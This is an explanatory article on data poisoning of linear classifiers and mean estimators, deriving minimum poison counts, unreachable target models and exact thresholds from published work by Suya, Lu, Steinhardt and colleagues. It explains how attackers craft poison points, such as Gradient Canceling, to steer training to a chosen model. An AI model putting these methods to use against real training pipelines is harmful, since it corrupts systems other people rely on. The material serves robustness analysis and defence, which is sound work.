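# Lower bounds on poison counts and unreachable target models in data poisoning

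## What does it mean to steer a learner to a chosen model by adding data?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker supplies training examples crafted to make the model misbehave in a way that suits the attacker. The usual example is a spam filter that retrains on incoming mail, including spam. Spammers can fill their messages with words common in legitimate mail until the filter's accuracy drops.

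An attacker may want to lower overall accuracy (indiscriminate poisoning), cause errors on one group of people, or have a single known input misclassified. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, handled such goals in two steps. The attacker first chooses a target model w*, a complete list of parameter values that already has the desired faults, and then looks for training examples that make the learner return w*. One experiment used Adult, a census dataset on which a classifier predicts whether a person's income is high or low. They picked clusters of low-income people whom the clean model classified perfectly, built a target model that labelled all of them high-income, and searched for points that would lead training to that model. This approach is attractive because the search for points depends only on the target, so one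 method serves any goal, as Miller explains in a blog summary of the same title.

The minimum number of points an attacker must add to reach a target model depends on how training turns data into parameters. So does whether some targets are unreachable no matter how many points the attacker adds.

### Training as minimisation

Suppose the developer has N labelled examples, called the clean set. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of numbers, such as pixel values or word counts, and y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier has a list of weights w, one for each number in x. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products to get a score w·x, and predicts the sign of the score. Many versions also add a constant, called the bias, to the score. The product y(w·x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

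A loss function converts the margin into a number that measures how badly the model fits the example. Two of them matter most here:

hinge loss: ℓ(w; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y(w·x))

logistic loss: ℓ(w; x, y) = log(1 + exp(−y(w·x)))

At a margin of 2 the hinge loss is zero and the logistic loss is 0.13. At a margin of −1, a clear mistake, they are 2 and 1.31. Training returns the w that minimises the average loss plus a penalty on large weights:

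(1/N) Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) + C·R(w), with R(w) = ½‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and C, the regularisation weight, sets the strength of the penalty. The hinge loss gives the linear support vector machine (SVM), and the logistic loss gives logistic regression. Both losses are convex, so any local minimum of the objective is also a global minimum. If C is positive, exactly one model minimises the objective, so "the model that training returns" is unambiguous.

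The gradient of the objective is the list of its slopes, one per weight. At a minimum every slope is zero, since otherwise a small step would lower the objective further. If the objective is convex, any point where the gradient is zero is also a minimum. The attacker can therefore test whether w* is a minimum without training, by checking whether the gradient there is zero.

For the logistic loss, one example contributes the gradient −yx / (1 + exp(y(w·x))), where y(w·x) is the example's margin. The factor multiplying −yx is 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.88 at a margin of −2, so a badly fitted example contributes a much larger gradient than a well-fitted one of the same size. For the hinge loss, the gradient is −yx when the margin is below 1 and zero when it is above 1. At exactly 1 the loss has a kink, and any vector between −yx and zero is a valid slope, called a subgradient.

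Now add m poison points. Training returns w* when

Σ_clean ∇ℓ(w*; xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ_poison ∇ℓ(w*; xⱼ, yⱼ) + (N + m)·C·w* = 0

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one example. The clean sum is a fixed vector once the attacker has chosen w*. The attacker can compute it but cannot change it, and has to find poison points whose gradients cancel it along with the penalty. The penalty carries the factor N + m because training weighs it against an average, so each added point brings its own portion of penalty with it.

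*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) turns this balance into a definition, calling a target w* reachable if some permitted poison set makes the training gradient zero at w*. For an SVM or logistic regression, this is equivalent to w* solving the training problem. For a neural network, the condition is weaker because the objective is not convex, and the gradient may be zero at a point where training would never stop.

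### What the attacker knows and may do

The main papers use the same threat model, a game between a developer and an attacker. The developer draws the clean set. The attacker sees all of it, knows the kind of model and the training procedure, and adds m points. The developer then trains on the combined data.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, defend the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge because security engineers regard reliance on secrecy as bad practice, and a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details anyway. They assume the attacker can only add data because systems constantly take in new reviews, feedback and insurance claims, whereas changing existing records would require breaking into the system first. The added points may have any features and any label within a constraint set, such as the set of images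 whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

Generous assumptions about the attacker make a lower bound apply more widely. If an all-knowing attacker needs at least 500 points, so does one who knows less or who must label every added example correctly. The bound does not extend to attackers who alter existing data. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), for example, concerns an attacker who adds no points but flips labels in the existing training set to get one particular test point misclassified. Each flip removes a clean example and adds one with the same features and the opposite label, so a count of flips and a count of additions measure different things.

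Even when an attacker only adds data, the amount of poison can be expressed in two ways. The poisoning ratio ρ = m/N divides the number of poison points m by the size of the clean set N, while the poisoned share λ = m/(N + m) divides it by the size of the final training set. They convert by λ = ρ/(1 + ρ) and ρ = λ/(1 − λ). The two are close at small budgets. For example, MNIST 1–7, which is used in many poisoning experiments, has 13,007 training images of handwritten ones and sevens. Adding 3% of the clean set means adding 390 images, which then make up 2.9% of the total. At larger budgets the two differ more. A share of 50% corresponds to a ratio of 100%, and any larger share corresponds to a ratio above 100%.

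The papers use ε for both quantities. Lu and colleagues use it for the ratio of poisoned to clean points. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define ε as the poisoned share of the whole training set, but then use the same ε when they restate Lu and colleagues' lower bound, which concerns the ratio. The slip is harmless at the 1% budget of most of their experiments, where the ratio is 1.01%, but it would not be at larger budgets.

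### Moving an average

The simplest learner for which all of this can be worked out by hand returns the mean of its data. It also minimises an average loss, since the mean is the w that minimises the average of ½(w − z)² over the numbers z. There is no penalty, and each number z contributes the gradient w − z.

Suppose the clean set is 100 numbers between −1 and 1 with mean 0, the attacker can add numbers from the same interval, and the target is w* = 0.2. At that target, the clean numbers contribute a total gradient of 100 × 0.2 − 0 = 20. Each added number z contributes 0.2 − z, which is at least −0.8 because z cannot exceed 1. The attacker therefore needs at least 20/0.8 = 25 points to cancel the clean gradient. Adding 25 copies of the number 1 is enough, since the 125 numbers then sum to 25 and have mean 0.2.

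For any target w* between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives m ≥ 100·w*/(1 − w*), so the poisoned share of the data must be at least w*.

| Target mean | Fewest added points | Ratio ρ | Share λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 900 | 900% | 90% |
| 1 | no finite number | – | – |
| 1.5 | no finite number | – | – |

The targets in the last two rows are unreachable for different reasons. A mean of 1.5 is not attainable, even by an attacker who supplies the entire training set, because no dataset drawn from the interval has that mean. A mean of 1 is attainable, because a dataset of only ones has it. But when the training set also includes 100 clean numbers that average 0, the mean stays below 1 however many ones the attacker adds. Classifiers also have unreachable targets, for less obvious reasons.

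All these counts depend on the constraint set. If the attacker could add numbers up to 2, the target 0.2 would take 12 points instead of 25, and 1.5 would become reachable with 300 points. With no limit, a single added value of 20.2 would be enough to reach 0.2. Steinhardt and colleagues make a similar point about classifiers: one poisoned point can in some cases change an undefended model arbitrarily. A penalty makes the attack harder here. With R(w) = ½w² and C = 0.1, the learner returns the mean divided by 1.1, so the attacker has to push the mean to 0.22, which takes 29 points instead of 25.

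The restriction to additions matters just as much. If ten of the clean numbers are −1 and the attacker can overwrite them with 1, those ten changes raise the sum by 20 and the mean to 0.2.

### Exact target, near miss, or any damage at all

"How many poison points does the attack need?" can mean at least three things, and they have different answers.

It can mean the fewest points that make training return exactly w*. For the mean and the target 0.2, that is 25.

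It can also mean the fewest points that bring the trained model within some tolerance of w*. If anything within 0.05 of the target will do, the attacker can stop at 0.15, which takes 18 points. The gap between the two counts can be much larger. The target 1 has no finite exact count, yet 9,900 points bring the mean to 0.99. For classifiers, Suya and colleagues define closeness by loss. A model is ε-close to the target if its loss exceeds the target's by at most ε on every possible example. One model can be close to another without the second being equally close to the first, so their lower bound on the points needed to get ε-close also assumes that closeness in one direction implies closeness in the other up to a constant factor. They prove this assumption for the hinge loss when weights and inputs are bounded.

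Finally, it can mean the fewest points that cause a given amount of damage through any model. Suppose the damage is done once the mean rises above 0.1. Then 12 points are enough, and needing 25 points to reach 0.2 doesn't protect the learner, because the attacker can choose a target that needs fewer points. Lu and colleagues express this case as a set of acceptable targets, made up of all the models that lose as much accuracy as the attacker wants. Poisoning succeeds if any one of them is reachable. In principle, the minimum number of points over the whole set answers the question, but they pass on a reviewer's warning that computing it may be infeasible for an ambitious set. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, instead fix the number of poison points and the constraint set, and ask for the highest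 error on fresh data that any permitted poison set could cause.

Of the three questions, a developer would usually care about the one on accuracy, which is also the hardest to answer. Most of the exact results concern a single fixed target.

### Why failed attacks settle nothing

An attack that succeeds with m points proves that m points are enough, but one that fails proves very little, since a different set of m points might have worked. For example, someone who added 25 random numbers from the interval would barely move the mean above, and might conclude that averages are hard to poison. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so surviving the known attacks does not show that a defence will survive a new one.

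In experiments by Lu and colleagues on the full MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, logistic regression trained on clean data was right 92.35% of the time. TGDA, one of the strongest earlier attacks, lowered that by 2.79 percentage points after adding 3% poison. When Lu and colleagues instead overwrote the model's weights directly, without poison or retraining, accuracy fell by about 71 points, even though the weights moved a shorter distance than under TGDA. Very bad models therefore existed within the distance that TGDA moved the weights. Either TGDA failed to find the poison that leads to them, or no such poison exists at the 3% budget.

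TGDA's small effect in this case was due in good part to the weakness of the attack. Their own method, Gradient Canceling, which searches for poison points that satisfy the balance equation above, lowered accuracy by about 23 points at the same 3%. Some of that drop came from poison points with values outside the range of the clean images. When they clipped the points to that range, accuracy fell by 11.28 points, still four times TGDA's drop. TGDA's result was therefore a badly misleading measure of how robust logistic regression is, and a better attack might do even more damage than Gradient Canceling.

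A lower bound rules out that possibility for a given target because it covers every permitted poison set. The argument for 25 points used only the most that one added number can contribute, so it applies to any attack. For classifiers, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues get a bound by comparing the target's loss with that of a rival model, and Miller describes the result as a way to check the optimality of any model-targeted attack. If an attack uses 1,000 points to produce a model and the bound for that model is 950, at most 50 points could be saved. If the bound is 400, the attack may be wasteful or the bound may be loose, and we can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

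## How does comparing two models' losses give a minimum number of poison points?

Training returns the target w* only if no other model has a lower total loss on the clean and poison data combined. On the clean data, many models have a lower loss than a deliberately bad target. The poison points have to make up that difference, so dividing it by the most that one point can contribute gives a minimum number of points. Suya and colleagues published a theorem based on this idea at ICML 2021.

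Pick any model w to compare with the target, and write L(w; clean) for the sum of its losses over the clean set. An attacker who gets training to return exactly w* must have added

m ≥ A(w) / B(w)

points, where

A(w) = L(w*; clean) − L(w; clean) + N·C·(R(w*) − R(w))

B(w) = sup over (x, y) of [ℓ(w; x, y) − ℓ(w*; x, y)] + C·(R(w) − R(w*))

A(w) is the advantage of w over w* on the clean set, penalty included. The penalty appears N times because these are totals.

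B(w) is the most that a single poison point can reduce that advantage. "Sup" (supremum) is the largest value the loss difference takes over the constraint set. The attacker gets that value from the example that w fits worst compared with w*. The rest of B(w) is the penalty added with each point, which helps the attacker when w has larger weights than w* and hinders the attacker when w has smaller ones.

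Every choice of w gives a valid minimum, so the largest minimum is the one to report. The model trained on clean data has the greatest A(w), but it usually doesn't give the largest minimum because its B(w) is also large.

### Why fewer points cannot work

Suppose the attacker adds m points of any permitted kind. On the clean set, the total for w is lower than the total for w* by A(w). Each poison point then changes the comparison by its own loss difference plus its portion of the penalty, and by definition that change is at most B(w). Over the combined data,

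(total for w) − (total for w*) ≤ −A(w) + m·B(w)

If m is smaller than A(w)/B(w), the right-hand side is negative. The comparison model then has a lower total loss than the target, so training cannot return the target.

The division works only if B(w) is positive. If A(w) is positive and B(w) is zero or negative, no poison point can reduce the advantage of w, so no number of points is enough. In the preprint, Suya and colleagues show separately that B(w) is positive when training can return w*. This proof requires w* to be the only minimiser, which the published version includes in its definition of an attainable model.

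The proof does not require the loss to be convex, and Suya and colleagues note in their conference slides that the bound applies to any loss function. For a non-convex loss, however, the bound assumes that training finds the global minimum, which no one can guarantee for a neural network.

### The average again, and a small classifier

In the mean example from the previous section, the 100 clean numbers average 0, all values must lie between −1 and 1, and the target is 0.2. The loss is ½(w − z)² with no penalty, so A(w) = 50·(0.04 − w²). For a comparison model below the target, the best poison value is z = 1, so B(w) = ½·[(1 − w)² − 0.64].

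| Comparison model w | A(w) | B(w) | Minimum m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the clean mean) | 2 | 0.18 | 11.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.085 | 17.6 |
| 0.19 | 0.195 | 0.00805 | 24.2 |
| approaching 0.2 | approaching 0 | approaching 0 | approaching 25 |

The ratio simplifies to 100·(0.2 + w)/(1.8 − w). As w approaches 0.2, it tends to 25, the exact count found earlier by balancing gradients. The clean mean has the largest advantage on the clean data but gives less than half that count.

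A classifier with a single weight behaves similarly. One example is an SVM with one feature x between −1 and 1, no bias and C = 0.1. Half of its 100 clean examples have x = 1 and label +1, and the other half have x = −1 and label −1. Training on the clean data gives w = 1, which classifies every example correctly. The attacker wants w* = −0.5, which misclassifies every clean example.

With w = 1 as the comparison model, A is 146.25 and B is 1.5375, so the attacker needs at least 95.1 points. With w = 0 the minimum is 105.1, and as w approaches −0.5 it tends to 105/0.95, or 110.5. The attacker therefore needs at least 111 poison points, which is more than the number of clean points. Adding 111 examples with x = 0.996 and label −1 is enough, because they balance the gradients at −0.5, up to rounding in the third decimal of x.

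### Comparison models near the target

In both examples the bound rose as w approached w*, and the same happens for every convex loss. Suya and colleagues do not prove this, but the proof takes only a few lines.

Suppose the comparison model w moves along the straight line towards the target w*, to w_t = w* + t(w − w*), with t between 0 and 1. A is a constant minus a convex function of the comparison model, so it is concave, and it is zero at w*. A concave function lies on or above the straight line between any two points on its graph, so A(w_t) ≥ t·A(w). B is a supremum of loss differences that are each convex in the comparison model, so it is convex. It is also zero at w*, which gives B(w_t) ≤ t·B(w). Halving the distance to the target therefore leaves at least half of A and at most half of B, so the ratio A/B cannot fall.

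So if a model w gives a bound, moving w towards the target w* gives one at least as good. In the limit, the bound depends only on the slopes of the losses at w*, which is the form Lu and colleagues use. In practice, w can't be moved too close to the target, because A and B are both tiny there and a small numerical error in either can change their ratio a lot.

This argument doesn't determine which line to follow. With one weight there are only two directions to try, but a linear classifier on MNIST 1–7 has 784 weights. Suya and colleagues use the models produced by their own attack, which adds one point at a time and retrains. They compute the bound for each of these models and keep the highest value.

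On MNIST 1–7 and on Dogfish, a dataset of dog and fish photographs, the bound peaked in the middle of the attack and then fell. Suya and colleagues took this as a hint that the bound might already be very tight, since running the attack for longer did not raise it. This is weak evidence because, by the argument above, moving the model at the peak straight towards the target would have given a bound at least as high, and possibly much higher. The later fall only means that the attack then approached the target from less useful directions. In the conference slides, they are more cautious and acknowledge that the computed bound may be loose.

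### Is the best possible bound exact?

For convex losses, the largest ratio over all comparison models is exactly the number of points an attacker needs, provided the attacker may give points fractional weights, so that an example can count as 0.3 of a point. Suya and colleagues do not claim this, but it follows from a minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory.

In a game with a fixed total poison weight m, the attacker spreads the weight over permitted examples, an opponent picks a comparison model w, and the score is the total loss of w minus the total loss of w*. The attack works if one spread of the weight keeps the score at zero or above for every w. If m ≥ A(w)/B(w) for all w, then for each w the attacker can keep the score at zero or above by putting all the weight on the example with the largest loss difference. This guarantee looks weaker because that example may change with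 w, whereas a real attacker has to commit to one poison set before training.

The score is convex in w and linear in how the attacker spreads the weight. If the constraint set is also compact (closed and bounded) and the loss is continuous in the example, then by a minimax theorem the attacker does no worse by choosing the spread before w is chosen, so a single spread works against every w. The smallest sufficient weight is then exactly the supremum of A(w)/B(w), provided B(w) is positive for every model other than w*. This condition holds if w* is the only minimiser for some dataset drawn from the constraint set. If the supremum is infinite, no finite weight is enough.

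Steinhardt and colleagues had already used a related argument for attacks that aim to cause high loss rather than to produce a chosen model. Their algorithm produces an upper bound on the loss and a candidate attack that gives a lower bound. Under their conditions, the gap between the bounds vanishes for large datasets.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) shows that an attack needs only two distinct examples, one per class, when the gradients available within each class form a convex set. But the weights on those two examples can be fractional, and real attackers add whole points, so rounding can matter.

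Requiring whole points can greatly increase the number needed to reach a target exactly. Suppose an attacker of the mean can add only the values 1 and −1 and has a target of 0.21. If fractional points were allowed, 26.6 would be enough. With m whole points, the sum of all the data must equal 0.21·(100 + m). That sum has to be a whole number, so m must be a multiple of 100, and the attacker needs 100 points, 71 of them ones. But 27 ones already bring the mean to 0.213, so using 73 more points brings it only about 0.003 closer to the target.

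The bound also depends on the constraint set being bounded. If features can grow without limit, the largest loss difference is usually infinite and the bound drops to zero. Suya and colleagues point out that such an attacker really is very powerful and may need only one point, so the zero bound is not a defect of the theorem. Lu and colleagues similarly show that, under the square loss, a vanishing amount of poison can induce any target. An attacker who can add values up to 200.2 needs a weight of only 0.1 to move the mean to 0.2.

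### Landing near the target

An attacker will often settle for a model close to w*. Suya and colleagues write their measure of closeness as a loss-based distance from one model to another:

D(w₁, w₂) = max over (x, y) of [ℓ(w₁; x, y) − ℓ(w₂; x, y)]

A model w is ε-close to w* if its distance D(w, w*) is at most ε. This distance is the supremum in B(w). It is not symmetric. For mean estimation, D(0, 0.2) is 0.18, while D(0.2, 0) is 0.22.

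Suppose training returns a model w′ that is ε-close to w*. The theorem applies to w′ too, but we don't know in advance which w′ training will return, so Suya and colleagues look for a bound that covers every such model. They assume that closeness also holds in the reverse direction, with w* being kε-close to w′ for some constant k. Three estimates follow.

- On each clean example, the loss of w′ is at most kε below the loss of w*. Over the clean set, L(w′; clean) ≥ L(w*; clean) − Nkε.
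- The largest loss difference between w and w′ is at most the one between w and w* plus the one between w* and w′. So D(w, w′) ≤ D(w, w*) + kε.
- If R* is an upper limit on the penalty R, swapping one model for another changes R by at most R*.

Putting these into the theorem gives

m ≥ [L(w*; clean) − L(w; clean) − N·C·R* − Nkε] / [D(w, w*) + C·R* + kε]

The preprint states this corollary twice with +kε in the denominator, but the last lines of its proof have −kε. The published version has +kε, which follows from the second estimate above.

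The minus sign would give false bounds. For example, if the clean set is 100 copies of −1 and the target mean is 0.8, adding 900 ones reaches the target exactly. With ε = 0.00205, a mean of 0.79 counts as close, and kε is 0.01795. When the target is compared with w = 0.72, the formula with a minus sign gives a minimum of more than 9,800 points, although 900 are enough. With a plus sign, it gives 331.

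Even with the right sign, the corollary often rules out nothing, because its numerator is negative for every w. In the mean example with target 0.2, stopping at 0.15 takes 18 points. The tolerance that admits 0.15 has kε of about 0.059, so the corollary subtracts 5.9 from an advantage that is never more than 2. Even if the attacker has to reach 0.19, which takes 24 points, the corollary gives a lower bound of only 5.

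The penalty term can also make the bound useless. For an SVM, Suya and colleagues note that R* can be taken as 1/C, because a trained model never does worse than the all-zero model, whose hinge loss is 1 on every example. N·C·R* then equals N, so the numerator can be positive only if the target's average hinge loss on clean data is above 1, which is worse than the all-zero model. Six SVM targets that they built for MNIST 1–7 had total clean losses between 1,767 and 5,428 over 13,007 images, an average of 0.14 to 0.42, so with R* = 1/C the corollary gives no useful bound for any of them.

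Suya and colleagues suggest tightening the penalty term by bounding R(w′) − R(w*) directly, but the factor k remains. For the hinge loss they prove k = r·q, where r limits the sum of the absolute weights and q the sum of the absolute features. Their proof uses a test example in which every feature has size 1/r. This example satisfies the limit q only if r·q is at least the number of features, which is 784 for MNIST. At their MNIST 1–7 tolerance of ε = 0.1, Nkε would then exceed a million, while the clean loss is a few thousand. A smaller k may well hold for particular models, but it would need its own proof.

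The tightest lower bound is the minimum, over all models w′ within the tolerance, of the best bound for w′. Suya and colleagues state this minimum but replace it with the corollary because it is hard to compute. In their experiments, they instead applied the exact theorem to the model their attack produced.

### Why the largest loss difference must be exact

Computing the bound involves searching over both comparison models and examples. A poor search over comparison models only weakens the bound, but a poor search over examples can make it false, because underestimating the denominator, B(w), inflates the ratio. In the mean example with w = 0.1, someone who found z = 0.5 instead of z = 1 would get B = 0.035 and report a minimum of 43 points, when the attacker needs 25.

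With the hinge loss, the maximum difference between two models' losses can be computed exactly. For a fixed label, each model's hinge loss is either zero or linear in x, so the difference between the two losses is linear on each of at most four regions. A convex solver can find the maximum on each region, and the largest of these is the supremum.

The difference of two logistic losses is not concave in x, so a gradient-based search may stop at a local maximum. Suya and colleagues ran such a search and reported no lower bounds for logistic regression because the values might have been invalid. Their attack still has a similar convergence guarantee if each search finds a loss difference within a constant factor of the largest. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) relies on the same distinction between valid lower bounds and effective attacks.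 An effective attack is enough to test whether poison degrades a classifier, and a local solver can find one.

An overestimate of B(w), though, only lowers the bound, so the bound stays valid. This suggests a way to get valid bounds for logistic regression, which Suya and colleagues do not pursue. The loss difference depends on an example only through its margins under w and w*. The method divides the range of margins under w* into slices of width δ. If linear inequalities describe the constraint set, as they do for limits on pixel values, a linear program finds the smallest margin under w within each slice. The loss of w at that margin, minus the loss of w* at the top of the slice, is at least as large as the loss difference for any example in the slice. The largest such value, over all slices and both labels, exceeds the true supremum by at most δ, because the logistic loss never changes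 faster than the margin does. The method needs one linear program per slice and label, and δ must be small compared with B(w) for the bound to stay useful.

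## What fraction of poison does a given linear model require?

For convex losses, the loss-comparison bound is highest when the comparison model is very close to the target, where only the slopes of the losses matter. Lu and colleagues use these slopes directly to derive the exact fraction of poison that a target linear model requires, provided the attacker can choose features freely. For logistic regression, computing that fraction takes one pass over the clean data and no training.

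### Cancelling the clean gradient

Write g for the average gradient of the clean examples at the target w*, and p for the average gradient of the poison points there. Leaving out the penalty for now, w* is reachable at a poisoned share λ if some permitted poison gives

(1 − λ)·g + λ·p = 0

Dividing by λ gives p = −g/ρ, so the poison's average gradient has to point in the opposite direction to the clean one and be 1/ρ times as long. At ρ = 3%, it has to be about 33 times as long.

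Let G be the set of all average gradients that permitted poison can have at w*. Theorem 1 of Lu and colleagues states that w* is reachable at share λ exactly when zero lies in the set of vectors (1 − λ)·g + λ·p with p in G, which means that −g/ρ lies in G. This restates the definition, but it is useful because G is convex, since blending two kinds of poison blends their average gradients.

In the mean example, the clean numbers average 0 and the target is 0.2, so g = 0.2. An added number z between −1 and 1 has gradient 0.2 − z, so G is the interval from −0.8 to 1.2. The point −0.2/ρ lies in that interval once ρ reaches 25%, which matches the 25 points per 100 found earlier.

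Lu and colleagues describe the poison as a distribution, the fraction of it at each example, so fractional weights are allowed. A restriction can also apply to the poison as a whole, such as a limit on how far its distribution is from the clean one. They require only that the clean distribution is permitted and that any mixture of permitted distributions is too. A target that is reachable at one ratio is then reachable at every higher one, because the attacker can fill the surplus with copies of the clean data and more of the same poison, mixed at the original ratio. So each target has a single cut-off, although for some targets no finite ratio is enough.

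### Reducing the problem to one number

With hundreds of weights, G is a complicated set. Linear models allow a shortcut because their loss depends on the features only through the score t = w·x. Write the loss as l(t, y) and its slope in t as l′(t, y). The gradient on one example is then l′(t, y)·x, a multiple of the example's own features, and its inner product with w* is the single number t·l′(t, y). Theorem 2 uses the extremes of that number over all permitted examples:

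a = inf t·l′(t, y)

b = sup t·l′(t, y)

If the attacker can use any features and w*·g is not zero, w* is reachable exactly when

λ > max{ w*·g / (w*·g − a), −w*·g / (b − w*·g) }

For losses with a < 0 < b, the attacker needs ρ > w*·g/(−a) when w*·g is positive and ρ > −w*·g/b when it is negative. Equality is enough if some example attains the relevant extreme, a in the first case and b in the second.

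To see why less poison cannot work, take the inner product of the balance equation with w*:

w*·g + ρ·(average of t·l′(t, y) over the poison) = 0

The average must equal −w*·g/ρ and lie between a and b. If w*·g is positive, the lower limit a implies ρ ≥ w*·g/(−a), and the negative case works the same way with b.

This step keeps only the component of each gradient along w* and discards the rest, so one might expect the resulting bound to be too low. It is exact because the attacker can arrange for the rest to cancel as well. Choose a score t and a label y for which t·l′(t, y) = −w*·g/ρ. (If no single pair gives this value, a blend of pairs does.) Then put the poison at

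x = (t / (w*·g))·g

which lies on the line through the origin in the direction of g. Its score under w* is t, as planned, and its gradient is

l′(t, y)·x = (t·l′(t, y) / (w*·g))·g = −g/ρ

So the poison cancels the clean gradient in every direction. When one pair (t, y) is enough, the poison set consists of copies of a single example.

The formula does not cover w*·g = 0. If g itself is zero, the clean data already balance at w* and the attacker needs no poison. Otherwise, every point on the line has a score of zero under w*, so moving a point outward makes its gradient larger without changing its score. For logistic regression, copies of one example with yx = 2g/ρ then work at any positive ratio ρ.

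### The threshold for logistic regression

For the logistic loss, let t be the margin y(w*·x). One example contributes −t/(1 + eᵗ) to the inner product. The contribution has no upper limit, since it grows roughly like −t when the margin is very negative, so b is infinite. Finding a means finding the maximum of t/(1 + eᵗ). Setting the derivative to zero gives (t − 1)·eᵗ = 1, whose solution is t = 1.2785. At that point eᵗ = 1/(t − 1), and substituting this shows that the maximum is t − 1, or 0.2785. The transition threshold is therefore

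τ = max( w*·g / 0.2785, 0 )

If the poison fraction is below τ, no poison set can produce w*, wherever its points lie. If τ is positive and the fraction is at least τ, copies of one example are enough. The minimum number of poison points is Nτ rounded up. Rounding up works because t/(1 + eᵗ) takes every value between 0 and its maximum, so each copy can contribute slightly less to offset the rounding.

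The inner product w*·g is the rate at which the average clean loss changes as all the target's weights scale up together. When it is positive, smaller weights would fit the clean data better, so the poison has to push the weights outward. Only examples that the target classifies correctly do that. An example contributes little along w* if its margin is near zero or so large that the loss is almost flat. The contribution is largest at a margin of 1.28, where it reaches 0.2785.

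When w*·g is negative, larger weights would fit the clean data better, so the poison has to favor smaller weights. Examples that the target misclassifies have this effect, and it grows without limit as they move farther to the wrong side of the decision boundary. If feature values are unbounded, a single example may be enough.

Other losses have their own constants, which follow from the definition of a:

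| Loss | Largest outward push (−a) | Margin at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential (used in AdaBoost) | 0.368 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.2785 | 1.28 |
| Square, labels ±1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Square, unlimited labels | no limit | – |

A larger constant does not by itself make a learner easier to poison, because w*·g also depends on the loss.

The constant 0.2785 appeared earlier in research on teaching. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) asked how few examples a teacher needs to make a learner return a chosen model when the teacher supplies the entire training set. With no clean data, the teacher has to counteract only the penalty. If the penalty adds ½K‖w‖² to the total loss, a linear SVM without a bias needs K‖w*‖² examples, rounded up, and logistic regression needs K‖w*‖²/0.2785. Their proof also projects the balance condition onto the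 target, and their optimal training sets also repeat a single example. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty, needs one example for any nonzero target.

Clean data and a penalty can act together. Training adds the penalty to the average loss, so in the balance equation every poison point brings its own portion of it. Repeating the projection with that term included gives

ρ ≥ (w*·g + C‖w*‖²) / (0.2785 − C‖w*‖²)

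as long as the denominator is positive. The penalty enters twice, once by adding to what the poison has to cancel and once by weakening each poison point. For the one-weight SVM in the previous section, the same calculation gives (0.5 + 0.025)/(0.5 − 0.025), or 110.5 points per 100 clean ones, in agreement with the loss-comparison bound. The constant there is 0.5 rather than 1 because features between −1 and 1 allow no margin above 0.5.

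### Least squares and the breakdown point

Under the square loss ½(t − y)², the slope is t − y, so each example contributes t(t − y). With unlimited features and labels, this can be any real number. Then a = −∞ and b = ∞, so any positive ratio is enough for any target. Lu and colleagues add that a penalty on the weights does not change this.

Suppose 1,000 clean examples all have x = 1 and y = 1, and the attacker wants the model to learn the weight −1. Adding one example with x = 1 and y = −2,001 achieves this, because the 1,001 labels then average −1. As the ratio of poisoned to clean examples shrinks, the poison has to become more extreme. Lu and colleagues saw this when they attacked a small regression problem with Gradient Canceling. They obtained the target at every ratio they tried, but with less poison the added points lay farther from the clean data.

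The contrast with logistic regression depends on the labels as well as the loss. If labels must stay between −1 and 1, t(t − y) is never below −0.25, so least squares also has a threshold, w*·g/0.25, for targets with positive w*·g. In the example just given, w*·g = 2, so the attacker needs 8 poison points per clean point, or 8,000 instead of one, even though the features are still unlimited.

The breakdown point, a related measure from robust statistics, is the largest proportion of outliers for which an estimate stays within a bounded distance of the clean-data estimate. *A Modified Late Arrival Penalised User Equilibrium Model* (2024) credits the measure to Hampel. Lu and colleagues note that regression with an unbounded convex loss, such as the square loss, has a breakdown point of zero because one added point can move the weights arbitrarily far. Their own result is more specific because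 the attacker chooses where the weights end up.

Logistic regression is different. At a target w*, a clean example with margin −d contributes at least d − 0.2785 to N(w*·g), and a correctly classified one contributes at least −0.2785. If the clean classes overlap, so that every choice of weights misclassifies some example, then scaling up the weights also scales up d for the misclassified examples, and τ grows roughly in proportion. A fixed ratio of poison therefore cannot make the weights arbitrarily large, however extreme the poison points are.

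Poison can also shrink the weights towards zero, which Chi and Scott (2011) call implosion in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*. They report a result by Croux and colleagues that with p features, 2p outliers can bring the size of the weights below any chosen value. In Chi and Scott's simulation, ten outliers were enough to hide the one relevant feature among 999 irrelevant ones. The threshold follows the same pattern, since w*·g shrinks towards zero as w* does, and the amount of poison required shrinks with it.

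Thresholds can also exceed 100%. *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures* explains that when outliers are added to the data, breakdown points can exceed one half, which some readers may think of as the maximum. In one of its examples, breakdown through gross outliers takes more than 650,000 added points.

### One thousand clean points

Suppose a logistic regression with one weight, no bias and no penalty is trained on 1,000 clean examples with yx = 1. It classifies all of them correctly if the weight is positive and none if the weight is negative. Training on the clean data alone never converges, because a larger weight always lowers the loss. Adding poison gives the loss a minimum.

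At the target −1, every clean margin is −1, so g = −1/(1 + e⁻¹) = −0.731 and w*·g = 0.731. Dividing by 0.2785 gives τ = 2.6253, or 2,626 poison points. At the target −0.1, g = −0.525 and w*·g = 0.0525, so τ = 0.1885 and 189 points are enough. Both models get every clean example wrong, so the damage is the same.

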